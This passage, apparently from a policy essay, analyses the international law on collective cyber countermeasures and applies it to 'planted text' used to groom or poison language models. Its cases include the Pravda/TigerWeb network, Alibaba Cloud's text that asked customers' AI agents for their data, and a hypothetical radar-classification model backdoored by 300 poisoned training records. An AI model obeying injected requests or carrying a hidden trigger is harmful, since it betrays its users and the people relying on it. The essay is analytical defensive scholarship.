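Collective self-defence, at the other extreme, requires an "armed attack", a term the ICJ reserves for the gravest uses of force. According to CCDCOE, France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that some cyber operations without physical effects might count as force. France would consider who launched the operation, how far it penetrated, what it did and what it targeted.

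NATO's leaders said at their 2021 Brussels summit that significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack in certain circumstances. They set no numerical threshold and left the alliance's council to decide each case.

### The dispute over collective countermeasures

Suppose the country whose ferries the contractor targeted has no cyber unit. It asks a stronger ally to disable the contractor's servers, which would normally violate the sovereignty of the state that hosts them. If the campaign broke international law, the victim could do this itself as a countermeasure. Lawyers disagree about whether the ally may do so on the victim's behalf.

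Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, separates two grounds on which an uninjured state might act. These are a request from the injured state and a breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community (an obligation *erga omnes*), such as the ban on genocide. Delerue finds that governments and scholars often confuse the two. Eleven states had taken a public position by February 2025.

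| Position | States | Conditions or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Poland | Estonia: to support a state directly affected. Costa Rica: on request, or for breaches of community obligations. Austria: community obligations. Poland: the general interest. Ireland: limited circumstances, particularly breaches of the most fundamental rules |
| Undecided | Denmark, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Denmark calls the law unsettled; the other two are open to requests for help |
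| Against | Canada, France | Canada sees too little state practice so far; France says the law does not authorise them |

The six supporters differ on which breaches would justify a joint response. A false story about ferries breaches, at most, an obligation owed to one country, so a government that requires a breach of community obligations could not justify disabling the servers under its own position. Costa Rica's position and Estonia's original statement are more permissive. Of the six NATO members among the eleven states, Estonia and Poland are in favour, Denmark and the United Kingdom are undecided, and Canada and France are against.

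Opponents of collective countermeasures rely on the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which held that the conduct alleged against Nicaragua could not justify countermeasures by a third state, particularly if they involved force. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) set out several replies in *Police Your Own*, a paper for CCDCOE's CyCon conference. Schmitt and Watts (2021) distinguish the case in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* because the United States had used force and lacked the injured party's consent. They also argue that weaker states need a way to get help from more capable ones.

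Strasberg and Gherezghiher argue that if allies can join a response only after an armed attack, a small country has a reason to call a serious intrusion an armed attack. Allowing milder joint measures might therefore make escalation less likely.

Supporters often argue that states should be able to take countermeasures for each other, since they may defend each other against armed attack. Jackson and Paddeu reject the comparison. They argue that every state has an interest in enforcing the ban on force because it is owed to every state, whereas most of the rules that a web campaign might breach protect only the country it targets.

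Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, also concludes that a state that has not been injured, directly or indirectly, may not take countermeasures for another, but may help the victim take them if the help breaks no other rule. For example, the ally could locate the contractor's servers and train the victim's engineers, while the victim's officials carried out the operation. This avoids the dispute, but it is slow if the victim has no engineers to train.

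CCDCOE's scenario describes a more serious attack than the ferry pages. A military unit of State B uses ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, against State A's hospitals, trains and courts. State A has no working cyber force and asks its allies to accuse State B publicly, impose travel bans and asset freezes on the perpetrators, and destroy State B's ability to launch such attacks.

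The accusation and the sanctions are lawful, but CCDCOE concludes that the allies may not attack State B's systems. The ransomware violated State A's sovereignty by disabling systems and disrupting the courts. It was not destructive enough to count as force, and it was not prohibited intervention because it did not try to compel any government decision. Sovereignty protects each state individually, so only State A may take countermeasures. The allies could act if State B had breached a rule that protects a common interest, such as the ban on aggression or a basic human right.

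Planted text will seldom breach such a rule. A national position reproduced by CCDCOE gives the example of a public online campaign that calls for violence against an ethnic group with the aim of destroying it, which could amount to incitement to genocide. Even then, the response would have to be proportionate.

CCDCOE describes collective countermeasures as a proposal for changing the law and cites support only from Estonia and New Zealand. Delerue later counted six supportive governments, but six out of more than 190 is weak evidence of a new custom. Scholars also disagree about countermeasures more generally. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint report by European and Chinese scholars, finds that the two sides agree that countermeasures exist in customary law but disagree on the conditions for using them in response to digital operations.

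### The CyCon paper's four-factor test

Strasberg and Gherezghiher, who work for the US Marine Corps' cyberspace command but write in a personal capacity, fear that without a common test, states will use collective countermeasures erratically. They adapt a test from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which some states cite to justify force against an armed group when the country it operates from will not or cannot stop it.

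Their test gives the most weight to the injured state's consent and cooperation. If that state cannot respond and asks for help, the case for helping is strong. If it could respond but chooses not to, only extreme necessity would justify an ally acting without its consent. This exception weakens their argument, because they also rely on consent to distinguish lawful help from the American conduct in *Nicaragua*.

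Necessity depends on the danger to the international community. The assisting state considers how severe and frequent the operations are, whether more are imminent, whether the effects could spread through supply chains or shared software, and how the attacker's skill compares with the victim's defences. A poisoned dataset that developers in forty countries use might rank high even if each developer suffered little harm, while a false story about one ferry company would rank low.

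The desired end-state is that the wrongful conduct stops. To achieve it, the assisting state has to choose the right target:

- If a state is responsible for the operation, the measures target that state.
- If a private group is responsible and the country it operates from could stop it but refuses, they target that country.
- If that country is unable to stop the group, they target the group itself.

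Finally, a joint response must comply with the ordinary law of countermeasures, which requires measures to respond to a breach, target the responsible party, be proportionate and reversible, and avoid force. A response on behalf of the ferry victim could fail this test even with the victim's consent, because it is unclear whether the pages breached any rule.

Measures against a private group's host country depend on the duty of due diligence. Strasberg and Gherezghiher derive this duty from the ban on aggression, so any state may enforce it. This derivation is hard to accept for planted text, since a government that ignores a contractor's false web pages is not failing to prevent aggression. They also describe due diligence as an obligation of conduct, which requires reasonable effort, not success. A poor country that tried and failed to stop the group may have met its obligation, which would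 leave no breach to justify measures on its territory.

Acting against a host country also requires less evidence than attributing an operation to a state, because investigators mainly have to locate the source. An attacker could exploit this by renting servers in a country it wants others to punish.

Strasberg and Gherezghiher call their test replicable, but two careful governments could apply it and reach opposite results, because it sets no minimum level of danger and does not specify how much danger outweighs a lack of consent. They acknowledge that many states may reject measures against private groups, and that multinational technology companies make it hard to define a country's territory online. Planted text makes territory even harder to define, because an author in one country can use a server in another to manipulate a model that a company trained in a third.

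### Proposals for AI systems and information campaigns

Lawyers developed these rules with intrusions and armed conflict in mind. Four recent initiatives address problems closer to planted text, but none sets a numerical threshold.

| Initiative | Status | Grounds for action | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Direct's recommendations | Suggestion | A sustained network, even without a serious single incident | None |
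| Kunertova's report for the Atlantic Council | Suggestion to NATO | Triggers that the allies would agree in advance | None |
| EEAS Deterrence Playbook | Official EU guidance on using existing laws | Conduct that meets the conditions for sanctions, prosecution or platform rules | None |
| Zannini's call to AI companies | An official's request | Suspected LLM grooming | None |

EU Cyber Direct's *Cognitive Resilience and the Expanding Risk Perimeter*, a blog post from an EU-funded research project, argues that the EU designed its response procedures for separate incidents, while influence operations build up gradually. It proposes treating a sustained network as grounds for action in its own right. Analysts would look for patterns listed in DISARM, the catalogue of manipulation techniques, such as coordinated amplification or the placing of stories before an event. Applying the same reasoning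 to language models, the post recommends tracking where training data comes from and detecting planted content before models absorb it.

The proposal's main evidence is a study of Russian drone incursions into European airspace in autumn 2025. The company Alto Intelligence analysed 49,906 articles from 20,029 profiles and found 25 clusters that became active around the incursions, often within minutes. Speed is weak evidence of coordination, because ordinary newsrooms also publish within minutes of a drone alert. The study also found that supposedly local sites republished material from RT and China's state news agency Xinhua, which is more useful because anyone can compare the texts. The proposal does not specify how long a network must operate, how many sites it must have or how much copied material would be enough.

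Kunertova wants NATO allies to agree on response triggers for attacks on their AI systems and to authorise commanders in advance, so that a fast attack does not cause paralysis. The allies would also agree on procedures for attribution and proportionality. Kunertova asks, without answering, whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation. The allies would have to accept the same answer when an adversary poisoned their own data.

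Kunertova also recommends that NATO not publish its exact thresholds. Secrecy stops attackers from staying just below a threshold, but they may also cross it by mistake if they don't know where it is. Even agreeing on the thresholds privately would be hard because the allies disagree about collective countermeasures. According to ComplexDiscovery, a forthcoming paper by Kasper and Veersalu identifies a common baseline in the allies' published legal positions, which could be a starting point.

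The EEAS's Deterrence Playbook, published in March 2026, divides an operation into its organisation, digital infrastructure and content, then matches each with sanctions, law enforcement, platform regulation or public exposure. A front company might face an asset freeze, for example, while police seize its fraudulently rented servers. The EEAS cites a 2025 case in which European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts.

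Targeting suppliers avoids the hardest step in attribution. Police who can prove that a firm sold accounts to fraudsters do not have to find out whether a state was also a customer. Police could use the same approach against firms that plant text for clients. The playbook lists "algorithmic manipulation" and "sabotaging an algorithm" as possible grounds for law enforcement, but whether either covers data poisoning depends on each country's law. Suppliers can also have honest customers, so shutting down a hosting company could take hundreds of unrelated sites offline.

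The playbook relies on laws already in force and adds no new powers. Member states control many of the tools, and the EEAS asks them to use those tools more consistently.

Zannini's call for AI developers to cooperate in detecting grooming, which MLex reported in April 2026, depends on their goodwill. A company that reports grooming reveals a weakness in its own product, and EU law may not require it to report. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers AI harms on those platforms but does not cover standalone chatbots.

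### Objections and replies

A threshold based on accumulation can lead to overreach because analysts may add together unrelated incidents. Suppose governments agree to act once they have linked 20 incidents to one state, and analysts wrongly link 5% of unrelated incidents to it. They would make about five wrong links if they examined 100 unrelated incidents, and about 27 if they examined 540, the number the EEAS recorded in 2025. In the second case, an innocent state would cross the threshold only because analysts had examined more incidents.

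One argument for counting incidents together is that planted text often works by accumulation. Each page may be trivial, so a rule that considered pages one at a time would never apply. Governments could reduce the risk of including an imitator's work by counting only incidents that share evidence an outsider would have trouble reproducing, such as payments from the same bank account, but they would then miss operations that hide their finances well.

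In *European Security and the Threat of 'Cognitive Warfare'* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Henning Lahmann objects more broadly that officials who speak of cognitive warfare assume a false story causes damage as directly as a missile does. He argues that research does not support this. Studies that find large effects on elections often mistake correlation for causation, and some accounts of Russian success rely on the operators' own boasts.

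The EEAS's findings give this objection some support. The EEAS reports that most of the operations it tracked in 2025 failed to attract meaningful engagement from real people, and that only Storm-1516 entered genuine public debate. It still wants to act against the others because it fears they will become normal.

When the immediate target is an AI system, rerunning it can prove that a planted page changed an answer, but not that the answer changed a vote. Sanctions and blocking do not require proof of an effect on votes. Countermeasures, however, must be proportionate to the injury, so governments need some estimate of the injury before they can use them.

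Lahmann's other concern is free speech. Software to detect hostile campaigns would have to monitor communications on many platforms and would probably need large amounts of personal data for training. It would also have to distinguish a foreign agent from a citizen who sincerely repeats the same claim. Lahmann notes that in 2023 Russian operators probably exploited a panic about bedbugs in Paris that they had not started, and it is unclear when that rumour would have become cognitive warfare. Governments also have no contract with citizens like the ones that let platforms moderate their users' posts.

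Governments might also discredit themselves. Lahmann imagines a citizen who distrusts the government and receives an official phone alert that a story about vaccine risks is part of a Russian campaign. The alert could strengthen the distrust that the campaign relied on.

The EEAS replies that its tools target conduct and money, not opinions. Sanctions cut off listed people's resources, and police act only on suspected crimes. This answer is convincing for a firm that sells fake accounts, but less so for platform rules, because the playbook's list of effects includes reducing the reach of "harmful" content, a broader category than illegal content. Lahmann accepts that some campaigns break the law, for example through war propaganda or hate speech, and that Europe should respond to those firmly.

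Measures limited to AI systems interfere less with speech in that people can still read a site that a developer has excluded from its training data. But the more people rely on assistants to find information, the more an exclusion resembles a ban. A government that supplied the list of sites to exclude would therefore need to publish its criteria and let site owners appeal.

### Three cases

The Pravda network, which has republished content from sanctioned outlets for years, fits EU Cyber Direct's idea of a sustained network. That is enough to justify sharing a list of its domains and blocking them in AI search tools, whatever its operators intended. The evidence also supports naming and sanctioning TigerWeb, and the EU has done both without establishing who TigerWeb's client was. The next step under the playbook would be to look at any companies within the EU's reach that still provide TigerWeb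 with hosting, domains or advertising.

The public evidence would not justify collective countermeasures. Investigators have not shown that the Russian state directed the sites or that publishing them breached international law. The EEAS says only that the network is "suspected" of LLM grooming. Russia controls Crimea, where TigerWeb is based, and seems unwilling to stop the firm, but the CyCon test still requires a breach, and publishing more lawful articles would not amount to one.

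Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the text that asked customers' AI agents for data, so attribution to the company is close to certain. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government was involved, and no government has reported an injury. Developers of AI agents would be justified in sharing the text and the address it gave, so that other agents ignore the request. Customers' governments could investigate under their own data protection laws. Sanctions would be disproportionate because, once the practice became public, the company promised to end it.

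The case also shows the risk of private retaliation. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* calls on governments to reject "hack back", in which companies attack their attackers. Alibaba Cloud used a similar tactic against customers it only suspected. IT之家 reported that the company has since promised to wait for conclusive evidence. This is a stricter standard of proof than any in the four initiatives, but the company alone decides when the evidence meets it.

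In the third case, which is hypothetical, several allies use the same AI model to sort radar contacts. Before an exercise, engineers discover that it labels as friendly any aircraft that transmits a certain sequence of codes. They trace the behaviour to 300 records that a subcontractor supplied as training data. Nobody has used the trigger yet.

The allies should share the sequence immediately and stop using the model, without waiting for attribution. They have reason to do so privately, since an announcement would lead the attacker to rely on other triggers. If intelligence then connects the records to a foreign military unit, that unit's government might say the subcontractor had mislabelled some data. Kunertova warns NATO not to move its red lines in response to claims of accident. This claim would be weak, because random errors would not put the same rare sequence in all 300 records.

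Planting the trigger may already have violated the allies' sovereignty. France would consider it a violation if the unit broke into a system to do it. Governments that require a loss of functionality for a violation could argue that a radar model nobody can trust has lost its function. Every ally that uses the model suffers this injury, so each could take countermeasures on its own behalf without relying on the disputed right to act for others.

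The national position reproduced by CCDCOE rules out preparing a response by placing "logic bombs" in foreign networks before any wrongful act has occurred. Hiding one afterwards would not work as a countermeasure either, because a secret trigger puts no pressure on a government that does not know about it.

A dormant trigger is not an armed attack. If hostile aircraft used the sequence to reach a base and bomb it, the bombing would be an armed attack regardless of the poisoned data. The case is harder if the trigger blinds the radar for ten minutes during a crisis and nobody is hurt. The Cyber Policy Portal describes a scenario in which one state destroys servers that another's military headquarters uses to communicate with its ships, and the servers take months to replace. Ten minutes of false labels would do much less damage, provided the allies had another radar system to fall back on.

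The discovery also affects how much proof the allies should want before taking countermeasures. Suppose that acting against the wrong state would cause 30 units of harm (W), and that doing nothing while an attacker was using the trigger would cause 70 (S). By the formula for accusations, W / (W + S), acting would cause less expected harm than waiting if the allies were more than 30% sure of the culprit, although they would still be legally responsible for a mistake. After they withdraw the model, waiting might cause only 10 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 75%. Kunertova's proposal to authorise commanders in advance therefore suits an attack in progress much better than a trigger that engineers have already found.
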